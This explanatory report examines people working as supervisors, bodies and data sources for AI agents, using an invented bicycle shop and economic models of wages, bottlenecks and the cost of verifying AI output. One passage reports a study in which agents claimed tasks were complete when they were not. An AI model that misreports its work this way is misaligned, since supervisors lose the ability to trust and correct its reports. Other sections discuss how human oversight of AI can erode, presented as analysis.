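# Humans as supervisors and bodies for AI agents, and whether this leads to human disempowerment

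## What it means for a person to be an input to an AI system

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software, money or people's labour, with little human input. If agents do most planning and desk work, people may earn their living mainly by checking the agents' work or by doing physical jobs that software cannot do. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about where that would lead. Some expect human labour to stay scarce and well paid. Others expect disempowerment, meaning a large and lasting loss of people's ability to shape their own lives or their society. This could happen even in a country where everyone has a job, if citizens have very little left to decide.

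### A bicycle shop with an agent in charge

Consider an invented business that buys used bicycles, repairs them and sells them online. (People have also built real shops and marketplaces in which AI systems hire humans.) The owner put in €20,000, instructed an AI agent to earn 8% a year on it without selling anything unsafe, and gave the agent access to a bank account and a messaging service. She also employs a mechanic. The work divides roughly like this:

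| Task | Who does it | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| Finding underpriced bicycles and bargaining with sellers | Agent | None |
| Approving any purchase above €400 | Owner | Supervisor |
| Collecting the bicycle and photographing it from six angles | Mechanic | Body |
| Diagnosing faults from the photographs and listing the repairs | Agent | None |
| Doing the repairs in the listed order | Mechanic | Body |
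| Ordering parts, writing advertisements, keeping the books | Agent | None |
| Reading a sample of replies to angry customers, signing the tax return | Owner | Supervisor |
| Marking each diagnosis right or wrong after opening up the part | Mechanic | Data |
| Filming repairs with a head camera, for sale to a robotics company | Mechanic | Data |

In the supervisor role, a person sets goals for AI agents, checks their output and is held responsible for the result. If a brake fails, for example, the injured buyer will sue the owner, not the software. In the body role, a person carries out physical or in-person tasks that an AI system chose and specified. AI-directed human labour is production in which AI systems do all the planning and instructing, and people carry out the instructions. In the data role, a person supplies the examples, corrections or ratings from which an AI system learns.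 One act can belong to two roles. When the mechanic marks a diagnosis as wrong, she catches an error and also supplies a training example that may later make her check unnecessary.

Technical writing also gives people the role of an AI agent's body, sometimes in systems designed to help people. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents that look after a person's health, learning and judgement. It lists human services alongside software tools, wearables and robots as channels through which such an agent acts, so a carer who brings the person medicine has the same role in the design as a robot that does.

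If the mechanic photographs a puzzling gear cable and asks a chatbot about it, she is using AI as a tool. She chooses the question, can ignore the answer, and decides when the job is finished. She does none of this when she works through the agent's repair list. Both cases could involve the same model, but they differ in who chooses the goal and who can change it.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, describes an agent as a system of four parts: a model, the surrounding software that supplies its tools and permissions, the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. It distinguishes this delegator from an operator, who approves or takes over particular actions, and from people who are only affected by the consequences. In the bicycle shop, the owner is the delegator, while the mechanic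 does most of the physical work without delegating anything.

The supervisor is a harder case, because setting goals is part of the role. An owner who supervises her own agent is much like a tool user. But suppose she hires a clerk to approve forty purchases a day under a policy the clerk did not write. The clerk can veto any one purchase but has no say in the business's goals. Human approval is then something the system consumes, like parts or electricity. Zhu and Cai warn against treating the existence of a takeover button as proof that anyone has effective control, and the clerk's job illustrates why.

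*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study, shows how mixed these positions can be in practice. The study gave agents their own email, storage and chat accounts, and twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks. When agents got stuck, people did small jobs for them, such as installing missing software by hand, and creating the email accounts took a lot of human help. But people also started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for instructions instead of using the scheduling features that would have let them carry on alone. In several cases an agent reported a task as complete when it was not, an error that a supervisor is there to catch. Some of the agents' dependence on people came from buggy software, and the models are no longer the newest.

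### What agents could do by late 2026

A common measure of AI capability is the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). By November 2026 the best models had reached about one human working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Results are lower on work that somebody actually wanted done. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished 46% of the research tasks its staff delegated that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The March figures were 23% and 13%, but The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole rise. On the Remote Labor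 Index, which consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, animation and data analysis, the best agent in July produced work that a reasonable client would accept in 16.1% of cases, up from a best score of 2.5% the previous October, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

How far to trust the longer horizons is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work. Ability also varies by type of task. OpenAI's agents did well on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Models' judgement also lags. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked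 models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, although Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the newest models were borderline, up from clearly below that a year earlier.

An agent of this generation could plausibly do most of the bicycle shop's desk tasks one at a time, but none of these figures is evidence that it could run the shop unsupervised for a year. The laboratories still describe people in something close to the supervisor role. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), agents carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, while people set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

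### The Human Agency Scale

The table above assigns each task to either a person or an agent, but most real work doesn't divide so neatly. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) offers a five-step scale for how much human involvement a task needs. This report adds the bicycle-shop examples.

- **H1:** the agent does the task alone (keeping the books).
- **H2:** the agent needs a little human input to do its best (an advertisement to which the owner adds a line about the bicycle's history).
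- **H3:** agent and person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone (valuing a rare old frame).
- **H4:** the agent cannot succeed without human input (settling a dispute with a furious buyer).
- **H5:** the agent cannot function unless a person stays involved throughout (renegotiating the lease with a landlord who has known the owner for twenty years).

The Stanford team applied the scale to 844 tasks in 104 occupations, using a US Department of Labor database of what each job involves. Between January and May 2025 they asked 1,500 workers how much collaboration with an AI system each of their tasks would need, and asked 52 AI experts what level was feasible with existing technology. Equal partnership, H3, was the workers' most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. On nearly half the tasks the workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.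 The experts rated 16 occupations as mostly H1, among them computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

The scale has held up better than the experts' ratings, some of which are already out of date. The experts placed only two occupations mainly at H5, aerospace engineers and mathematicians, and in October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs. The experts also agreed only moderately, scoring 0.51 on a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement.

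The scale's more important limitation here is that it grades how much a task needs a person without grading how much the person decides. The word "agency" in its name obscures this. The study covered only computer tasks and defined agents as unable to act physically, so the mechanic's repairs fall outside it. If the scale were applied to them anyway, they would get a high score, H5, because no repair happens without her, even though she has almost no say in the work and follows a list in an order that software chose.

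### Pay, scarcity and the labour share

Whether being needed is worth anything depends on how the agent affects the value of a person's work. Economists break jobs into tasks, pieces of work that one could in principle hand to somebody else. Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when it makes the other less valuable. The agent complements the mechanic because it finds more bicycles worth buying than the owner did, so there is more to repair and an hour of the mechanic's time is worth more. It is a substitute for the student who used to write the advertisements.

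Pay tends to follow the value of the last hour worked rather than the importance of the work as a whole. Suppose a mechanic spends her first hour each week on brakes, which adds €90 to sales, and her fortieth polishing rims, which adds €18. The shop gains nothing by paying more than €18 for that last hour. If equally good mechanics are easy to find, it need not pay more for the other hours either, because it can replace whoever does the brakes with whoever polishes the rims. The shop would close without mechanics, yet it may still pay each of them little. Unions, minimum wages and habit all move real wages away from this rule, but it explains why AI could need people without making them rich.

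The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. When the elasticity is below one, every input is essential, and a shortage of any one caps total output no matter how plentiful the others become. A task that limits output in this way is called a bottleneck task. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for human work.

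A standard formula shows how the two fit together. Let output be Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where A is the amount of AI work, H is the amount of human work, and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). Hold H at 1, raise A from 1 to 100, and let each input earn the value of its last unit:

| Elasticity | Output | Pay per unit of human work | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 → 1.98 | 0.50 → 1.96 | 50% → 99% |
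| 2 | 1 → 30.25 | 0.50 → 2.75 | 50% → 9% |

With the low elasticity, a hundredfold increase in AI work less than doubles output, because human work is the bottleneck, and nearly all the income goes to people. With the high elasticity, in the second row, output grows thirtyfold and people receive a small share of it, but each worker still earns more than in the first case. The second row may therefore be better for living standards, but it is worrying if people's political influence depends on their share of income.

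Both rows assume that AI cannot do the human part at all. Once a robot can true a wheel, the cost of running the robot caps what the mechanic can charge for that job.

### Three kinds of loss

People who say AI will leave workers "disempowered" may mean any of three losses, and each can happen without the other two.

One is deskilling, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that used to exercise it. The owner of the bicycle shop once kept her own accounts, but after two years with the agent she can no longer read a balance sheet. She still runs her own business and votes as she did before. Good results can hide this kind of loss. Ding and colleagues point out that AI can improve a document while its author comes away understanding less.

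Another form of disempowerment is losing control over one's own work. A bicycle mechanic who takes instructions from an AI system may keep her skills, or even improve them because she repairs so many bicycles. But she no longer chooses which repair comes first, whether an old frame is worth fixing, or when to stop for lunch. She still has her rights as a citizen, and if enough mechanics dislike the arrangement, they can strike or press for a law against it.

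The remaining loss is collective, and it can happen even when each person has a full and independent working life. For example, a country's people could be skilled craftspeople who own their workshops and take no orders from machines, while their government draws nearly all its revenue from a few companies that run data centres and staffs its police and army with automated systems. If the craftspeople all stopped work, the government would not need to respond. They would have lost their economic leverage, which is the influence people have because others would be worse off if they refused to work, pay taxes or fight.

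### The chain of claims

The pessimistic argument about humans as supervisors and bodies for AI is that people will come to work mainly as inputs to AI systems, that working this way will weaken their skills and reduce their say over what they do, and that this will lead to a lasting loss of human influence over society.

One of these claims can be true without the others. If agents need human hands for fifty years and nobody finds a replacement, people would be inputs in the fullest sense, yet they might hold more leverage than workers do now, because a refusal to work would stop everything. If robots instead take over the mechanic's job within a few years, as in one scenario where human work for AI is the middle stage of three, her time as an input would be too short to dull her skills much. The collective loss of influence could follow anyway, because nobody would need her any longer.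 The claim about influence therefore doesn't depend on the claim about skill. Mechanics could lose the ability to hear a worn bearing while their votes still counted, and keeping that ability would do little to protect their influence if nobody needed it.

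## The view that people stay valuable because they are the scarce input

Many economists expect automation to make the work that people still do more valuable. Computers offer a precedent. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the share of American business income going to computer equipment has fallen since 2000, from 4.3% to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that firms use vastly more of it with a smaller share of their income, and the money went to whatever stayed scarce. On this view, AI will follow the same pattern and human work will stay scarce, or as Jones (2026) says in the lecture *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, "Talented people are the scarce input."

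*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who argued in 2015 that most work needs several essential inputs, so making some of them cheaper almost always raises the value of the others. Autor was drawing on a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, who named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

### The weak-links model

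Jones and Tonetti, two growth economists at Stanford, describe an economy whose output depends on a long list of essential tasks. In its simplest form:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is assumed to be below one. The exponent inside the sum is then negative, so a task in infinite supply adds zero to the sum, and the other tasks, called the weak links, keep output finite.

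Within a single task, however, people and machines are perfect substitutes in the model, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. A machine therefore competes with people who do the same task and raises the value of people who do different ones.

Suppose that tasks with a share s of national income become free and unlimited. Their terms drop out of the sum, and output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). With σ at 0.5 the outer exponent is 1, which leaves 1/(1−s). Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinite software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98 and make the country about 2% richer. Other values of σ give different answers:

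| What becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive labour (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, in line with a survey of estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on the subject, likewise gives 19% for replacing all cognitive labour. The second row of the table shows how much the result depends on this one parameter.

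Whoever does the remaining tasks can gain a lot even from these modest increases in output. At σ = 0.5, free cognitive work raises GDP by half, and all of that GDP now pays for the other tasks. Payments for those tasks therefore rise 2.25-fold, from two-thirds of the old GDP to one and a half times the old GDP. Some of this income goes to the owners of machines and buildings, but electricians and nurses would do very well.

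The calculation leaves the displaced office workers idle, though. If they retrained as electricians, output would rise further and electricians' pay would rise less. In *GATE* (2025), a larger model of AI automation, the tasks that machines cannot do likewise hold back output less when people move into them faster. The high value of the remaining work thus depends partly on other people being slow to take it up. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) reaches a related result, that thinly staffed tasks hold back productivity and the crowding of workers into a few tasks drives wage inequality.

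### What seventy years of American data suggest

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to ask where past growth came from. They look at total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and capital do not explain. It grew by 1.2% a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. They estimate that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs over that period.

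They then imagine that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving at the historical rate. At least 87% of the productivity growth to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the growth came from automating more tasks, because when machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the tasks people still do slowly soon limit growth.

Other figures in the same paper are probably the best evidence for the scarcity view. In 1950 people did about 67% of the tasks in private business and earned 65% of the income. By 2023 they did only 19% of the tasks but still earned 58% of the income, so the share of income they earned per task had roughly tripled.

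The main weakness in Jones and Tonetti's analysis is how they counted the tasks, which they call a "heroic measurement". They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. The basic finding holds when the elasticity varies between 0.1 and 0.5, although the lost growth ranges from 57% to 134% (above 100%, productivity would have fallen). The finding is much more sensitive to ChatGPT's automation rate. Halving that rate shrinks the machines' lead in annual improvement from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for lost growth in that case. The estimates are also still changing. The abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduced in February put the machines' lead at 5 points or more, on a slightly different definition, and the March draft put it at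 3 or more.

### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Higher output funds more research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output again. They simulate this loop at two speeds.

In one version, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been with no acceleration. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040, and makes income infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Income becomes infinite in the model because growth feeds on itself. This is not a literal forecast, and the date is useful mainly as a measure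 of how long the weak links can delay runaway growth. The gap between the versions comes largely from how fast firms automate the tasks people still do: about 1.7% of them a year at the start in the slow version and 4% in the fast one.

Who gets the income depends on something else, namely what happens to the very last tasks. For the slower version the long-run outcomes are:

| Fate of the last human tasks | Share of income going to capital | Growth |
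|---|---|---|
| 3% of tasks stay human for ever | Falls to zero | Slows to 0.5% a year |
| Human tasks dwindle but never quite vanish | Stays near 36% | Climbs very slowly towards 19% a year |
| Machines take over every task | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

So people end up with all the income if 3% of tasks are permanently theirs, about 64% if their tasks dwindle but never vanish, and none once machines do every task. In the slower version, the three growth paths look the same for about 75 years, so workers could hardly tell from growth statistics which one they were on. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, finds the delay somewhat reassuring because it may give humanity time to deal with inequality and politics.

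### Doing fewer things better

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply similar reasoning to the tasks within a single job. In their model, the qualities of these tasks multiply together, so doing one task badly reduces the value of the others. A worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among the tasks, so when a machine takes over one, the worker spends the freed hours on the rest and does them better.

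Suppose a bicycle mechanic works 40 hours a week on four tasks: diagnosing faults, repairing, test-riding and dealing with buyers. The quality of each task is the hours she spends on it divided by ten, and the shop's output is the product of the four qualities. If she spends ten hours on each task, every quality is 1 and so is output. If a machine takes over the diagnosing, she has 13.3 hours for each of the other tasks. Their quality rises to 1.33, and output becomes 1.33³, or 2.37, times the quality of the machine's diagnoses. The shop can produce more than before even if the machine diagnoses only half as well as she did.

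Suppose next that machines take over everything except dealing with buyers, which she now does for all 40 hours at a quality of 4. As the machines improve, and ignoring what they cost, the shop's output changes like this:

| Quality of the machines | Output with the mechanic | Output if machines do everything | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
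| 3.5 | 172 | 150 | 21 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

Her contribution grows ninefold and then disappears. One reader of *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay that works through the model, drew this lesson for office workers: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not."

Even before that point, jobs can disappear even as workers become more valuable. If each mechanic makes twice as many good bicycles, the shop keeps all its mechanics only if lower prices double sales. Firms also have most to gain from automating jobs with few tasks, because they can automate every task and save the whole wage. The essay therefore expresses more concern about long-haul truck drivers and warehouse workers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on the usual indices of exposure to AI, which measure the share of a job's tasks that AI could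 help with.

Radiologists are the standard real-world example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would be obsolete within five years. *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't* reports that the Mayo Clinic now employs 55% more radiologists, and according to Jones's lecture, the profession as a whole has grown and earns more. This fits the model, since radiologists do much besides reading scans, but rising demand for scans could also explain it.

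Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose routine tasks computers took over in much the same way. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% as their numbers fell by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% as their numbers grew by 175%. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, explains how this can happen. If software removes the simple part of a job, such as routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it, whereas if it removes the demanding part, many more people can do the rest. Firms needed far more inventory clerks than before and still paid them less, which suggests that being needed is not enough to protect workers' pay.

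### Comparative advantage and the price of food

Everything so far assumes that machines cannot do some tasks, or do them badly. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, asks what happens if AI becomes better than people at everything. His answer is that people might still have well-paid work because of comparative advantage: it pays each producer to specialise in whatever costs them the least other output. Here is an invented example with two products:

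| | Contracts checked per hour | Advertisements written per hour | Cost of one advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI server | 100 | 20 | 5 contracts |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 contract |

The server is far better than a person at both writing advertisements and checking contracts. But in the three minutes it takes to write an advertisement, it could check five contracts. If a person writes the advertisement, the server can check those contracts instead. An employer can therefore pay her up to the value of checking five contracts for an hour's work, although she could check only one in that time. The argument works as long as servers are scarce enough that their time has better uses.

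Comparative advantage sets no minimum on what a person can earn. Suppose a server can check 100 contracts an hour, and a woman who works on advertisements for an hour frees enough server time to check five. If server time costs €200 an hour, competition pushes the price of checking a contract down to €2, and she can earn up to €10 an hour. If server time falls to €2 an hour, she can earn at most ten cents. She still has a comparative advantage in advertisements, but whether she can live on it depends on whether food and rent have become cheaper too.

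People may not stay valuable, according to Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, where AGI means AI that can replace people in every kind of work. Growing food takes land, which computer hardware also needs and investment cannot multiply. Suppose output equals A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1, where A is the level of technology, L is human and AI labour together, K is machines and buildings, W is land, and the exponents are made up for illustration. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land, the value of one more hour of work falls by half. Doubling A would restore it. Epoch AI thinks technical progress could keep wages rising in this way for many years, but not forever, because physics limits how productive technology can become.

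In a purely human economy, starvation sets a floor under wages, because workers become scarcer when pay is too low to live on. In an economy full of AI workers, wages can fall further, to the cost of running an AI that does the same job. One author writing for Epoch AI guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below human subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These guesses concern only wages, and people could also live on dividends, state benefits or charity.

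Smith's position is closer to this than the dispute suggests. When he reposted the essay two years later on his blog, Noahpinion, he stressed that he had called plentiful, well-paid work possible rather than certain. *On comparative advantage and AGI* uses horses to show why comparative advantage alone cannot settle whether there will be such work. People still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer than before the car, and no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

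Comparative advantage can also fail inside a firm. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps and find that a firm may do best by giving AI a step that people do better if AI already does the neighbouring steps. For example, a bicycle-shop owner might write better captions than her agent but still not find it worthwhile to stop the agent halfway through an advertisement to write them. Consistent with the model, Demirer and colleagues find that in existing automation AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

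### How long the last tasks stay human

The weak-links argument gives a reason to expect that some input will stay scarce, but that input need not be people. If machines can do all the work and electricity is scarce, the income from scarcity goes to the owners of power stations rather than to workers.

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that they expect people to do for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will overtake people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs to grow. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a later draft by Jones and Tonetti, which also lowers the elasticity to 0.2. He argues that the elasticity stops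 mattering once the weak links are no longer human. He is right about how the model works, but his date is much shakier because it depends on physical skills improving as fast as scores on cognitive tasks have.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises how the model handles innovation. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. This is a serious objection, because the more scarcity raises an electrician's pay, the more a robot electrician is worth. The model also has no separate loop in which AI research speeds up AI research, and its data mostly predate current systems. The essay also suggests that if people and machines do the bottleneck tasks together, better AI could speed up growth by making those people more productive, without replacing them.

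The fast simulation addresses part of this criticism. It assumes that machines everywhere improve at the computer industry's pace, and the weak links still remain a constraint until almost 2060. It does not cover the sudden arrival of a general-purpose robot that could learn most of the remaining tasks at once. If that happened, people might earn scarcity pay for only a few years. In the economist Pascual Restrepo's long-run model, the cost of the compute that could replace a worker eventually limits that worker's pay.

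### Whether scarcity gives workers a say

Even while people remain the weak link, high pay need not bring control over the work. The weak-links model has no variable for who chooses the goal. In the essay that goes with his lecture, Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert. Someone who makes that decision has real control over the work. An electrician rewiring a building may not, because an AI system could plan the whole job and specify every cable, leaving her in the body role. Her pay in the model would be the same.

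How much a worker can demand depends on what happens if she refuses to work. The mechanic who deals with buyers while machines do everything else adds 3 of the shop's 4 units of output when the machines' quality is 1, so the shop would lose three-quarters of its output without her. When their quality is 3, she adds nine times as much, but the shop would lose only a quarter of its output without her. She could therefore earn far more and still have less bargaining power. Electricians whose work no machine can do are in a much stronger position, provided they can organise and employers cannot bring in other electricians.

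Firms also decide which tasks make up a job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that regrouping tasks can preserve a senior job while eliminating the junior one that used to include the automated task. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) identifies control over workers' time as a motive for automation. Workers on hourly pay may spend extra time on tasks they enjoy, and an employer who cannot easily cap that time can automate those tasks instead. Both papers are theoretical, so they show what firms could gain from these choices but not how often firms make them.

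Pay can even rise because a job has become worse. In *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), work becomes less meaningful to people once a machine could credibly do it, even if the firm keeps them on. The firm has to pay more to make up for that loss if wages adjust fully, but workers bear some of it if wages adjust only partly.

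## The view that supervising AI becomes the main human job, and may undermine itself

If some tasks stay with people and keep their value, supervising AI could be the largest of them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do. They cite factory work as a precedent. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution were manual labour, whereas factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots, check quality and deal with breakdowns. Narayanan goes further in slides for a World Bank conference, where he predicts that most tasks will be of this kind. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), he and Kapoor use programmers as their test case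 because AI's abilities are most advanced in that profession.

Specification takes a lot of work. In outsourced software development, for example, much of the effort goes into describing exactly what the client wants. Firms will be tempted to let AI systems work for longer without human involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the resulting errors to deter them from doing so, since badly controlled AI is bad for business.

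They prefer oversight methods that need less human attention than having a person approve every action: periodic audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, automatic cut-offs, narrow permissions, and reversible actions. They argue that requiring approval for every action gives up most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins.

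*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out a weakness in the factory comparison. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines took over that too. Checking a contract takes much the same abilities as drafting one, so a system that learns to draft may also learn to check. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their expectation that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. If it does, the history of factories is weak evidence about who will control it.

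### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) also expect checking AI's work to become the scarce human contribution, but they doubt people can keep doing it. Their model gives every task two costs.

The cost of automating a task is i/K, where i is the task's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and K is the available computing power combined with recorded knowledge. Doubling K halves the cost of automating every task. Firms use an agent for a task when this cost is below the wage.

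Verifying the result costs w × t/S, where w is the checker's wage, t is the time before a mistake becomes apparent, and S is the checker's experience. A compiler reports a programming error in milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up may take years to show. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often predict the outcome early. Firms pay for a check only if it costs less than B, the most that avoiding a failure is worth to them.

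More computing power lowers the cost of automating a task but not the cost of checking the work, which depends on human time and on experience that takes years to build. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the difference between the share of tasks agents can profitably do and the share people can affordably check. If agents can do 70% of tasks and people can check 40%, the gap is 30 points. The share of tasks that agents can do but people cannot affordably check may be larger than the gap, because some of the 40% may be tasks that agents cannot do. If agents can do only 25 of those 40 points, that share is 45%.

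The formula is questionable in counting the expert's wage for the whole time until the outcome is known, since nobody pays an investor by the hour to wait five years. Catalini and colleagues reply that the investor remains answerable for the outcome during that time. But early warning signs often reveal a bad decision long before the final result, so the formula probably exaggerates how much long-term work is impossible to check.

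The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples are invented:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: matching the bicycle shop's books to its bank statements | Runaway Risk Zone: judging from photographs whether a frame will crack next year |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: straightening a bent wheel | Pure Tacit Zone: deciding whether a move into racing bicycles would damage the shop's name |

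### When skipping the check pays

Suppose a company certifies used bicycles as safe, working from sellers' photographs. Buyers pay €20 per certificate. An AI agent writes each one for €0.50, and a mechanic charges €18 to take the bicycle apart and check that the certificate is right. Without her check, one certified bicycle in a hundred has a cracked fork, and each missed crack causes €3,000 of injury and damage on average. Forks tend to fail a year or more later, when it is hard to prove that the crack was already there, so the company pays for only a tenth of the harm.

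| Per certificate | With the mechanic's check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €20.00 | €20.00 |
| Agent | €0.50 | €0.50 |
| Mechanic | €18.00 | – |
| Compensation the company expects to pay | – | €3.00 |
| **Company's profit** | **€1.50** | **€16.50** |
| Harm that riders bear themselves | – | €27.00 |
| Profit minus that harm | €1.50 | −€10.50 |

The company earns eleven times as much if it skips the check, but society is worse off. A competitor that skips it could cut the price to €5 and still make €1.50, while a company that does the check loses money below €18.50. Buyers cannot tell which certificates come from a company that did the check.

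Here the model's B is only the €3 in compensation that a check would avoid, while the check costs €18. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a deal an externality. Catalini and colleagues call this one a "Trojan Horse", because the faulty output looks just like good output until it fails. They measure it as (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the amount of agent work, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ is alignment, the degree to which the system does what people intend. With 10,000 certificates, no checks and alignment of 0.99, the formula gives 100 dangerous bicycles certified as safe.

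Narayanan and Kapoor have evidence that markets can punish carelessness. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that Waymo has led self-driving car companies in safety and done best commercially, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a car crash is immediate, public and easy to trace to the company, and regulators could take licences away, whereas the fork fails quietly a year later. They also list meatpacking, steamboats and mining among the industries where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation stopped them. Their disagreement with Catalini and colleagues is therefore narrower than it first appears. Markets can reward checking where failures come quickly and the company bears the losses, but they do so much less where failures are slow and other people bear them.

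### How the supply of checkers runs down

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person reviews or approves what AI does. Catalini and colleagues call this arrangement unstable because it uses up the expertise it depends on.

Experts learn by doing simple work, often alongside someone more skilled. If agents take over this work, firms save money now but later have fewer people who can check the agents. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop. In their simplified model, experience grows with the share of time people spend practising and fades at a rate d, so it settles at that share divided by d.

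Suppose experience fades at 10% a year. If people spend 60% of their time on hands-on work, their experience settles at 0.6/0.1 = 6. If agents then reduce that share to 20%, experience gradually falls towards 2. At an unchanged wage, the cost of a check rises by 73% after ten years and eventually triples, but it rises by only 7% in the first year, so a firm that looked only at its first-year accounts would see little wrong. As early evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

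The unchanged wage matters because, elsewhere in the paper, an expert's pay rises faster than her experience. If pay grows with experience to the power of 1.5, someone with twice the experience costs 2.8 times as much per hour and needs half the time, so her checks cost 41% more. By that formula, a less experienced workforce would check more cheaply, which is the opposite of the Missing Junior Loop. The loop still makes sense if pay rises because experts have become scarce, but the model does not work out wages, so it does not reconcile the two effects.

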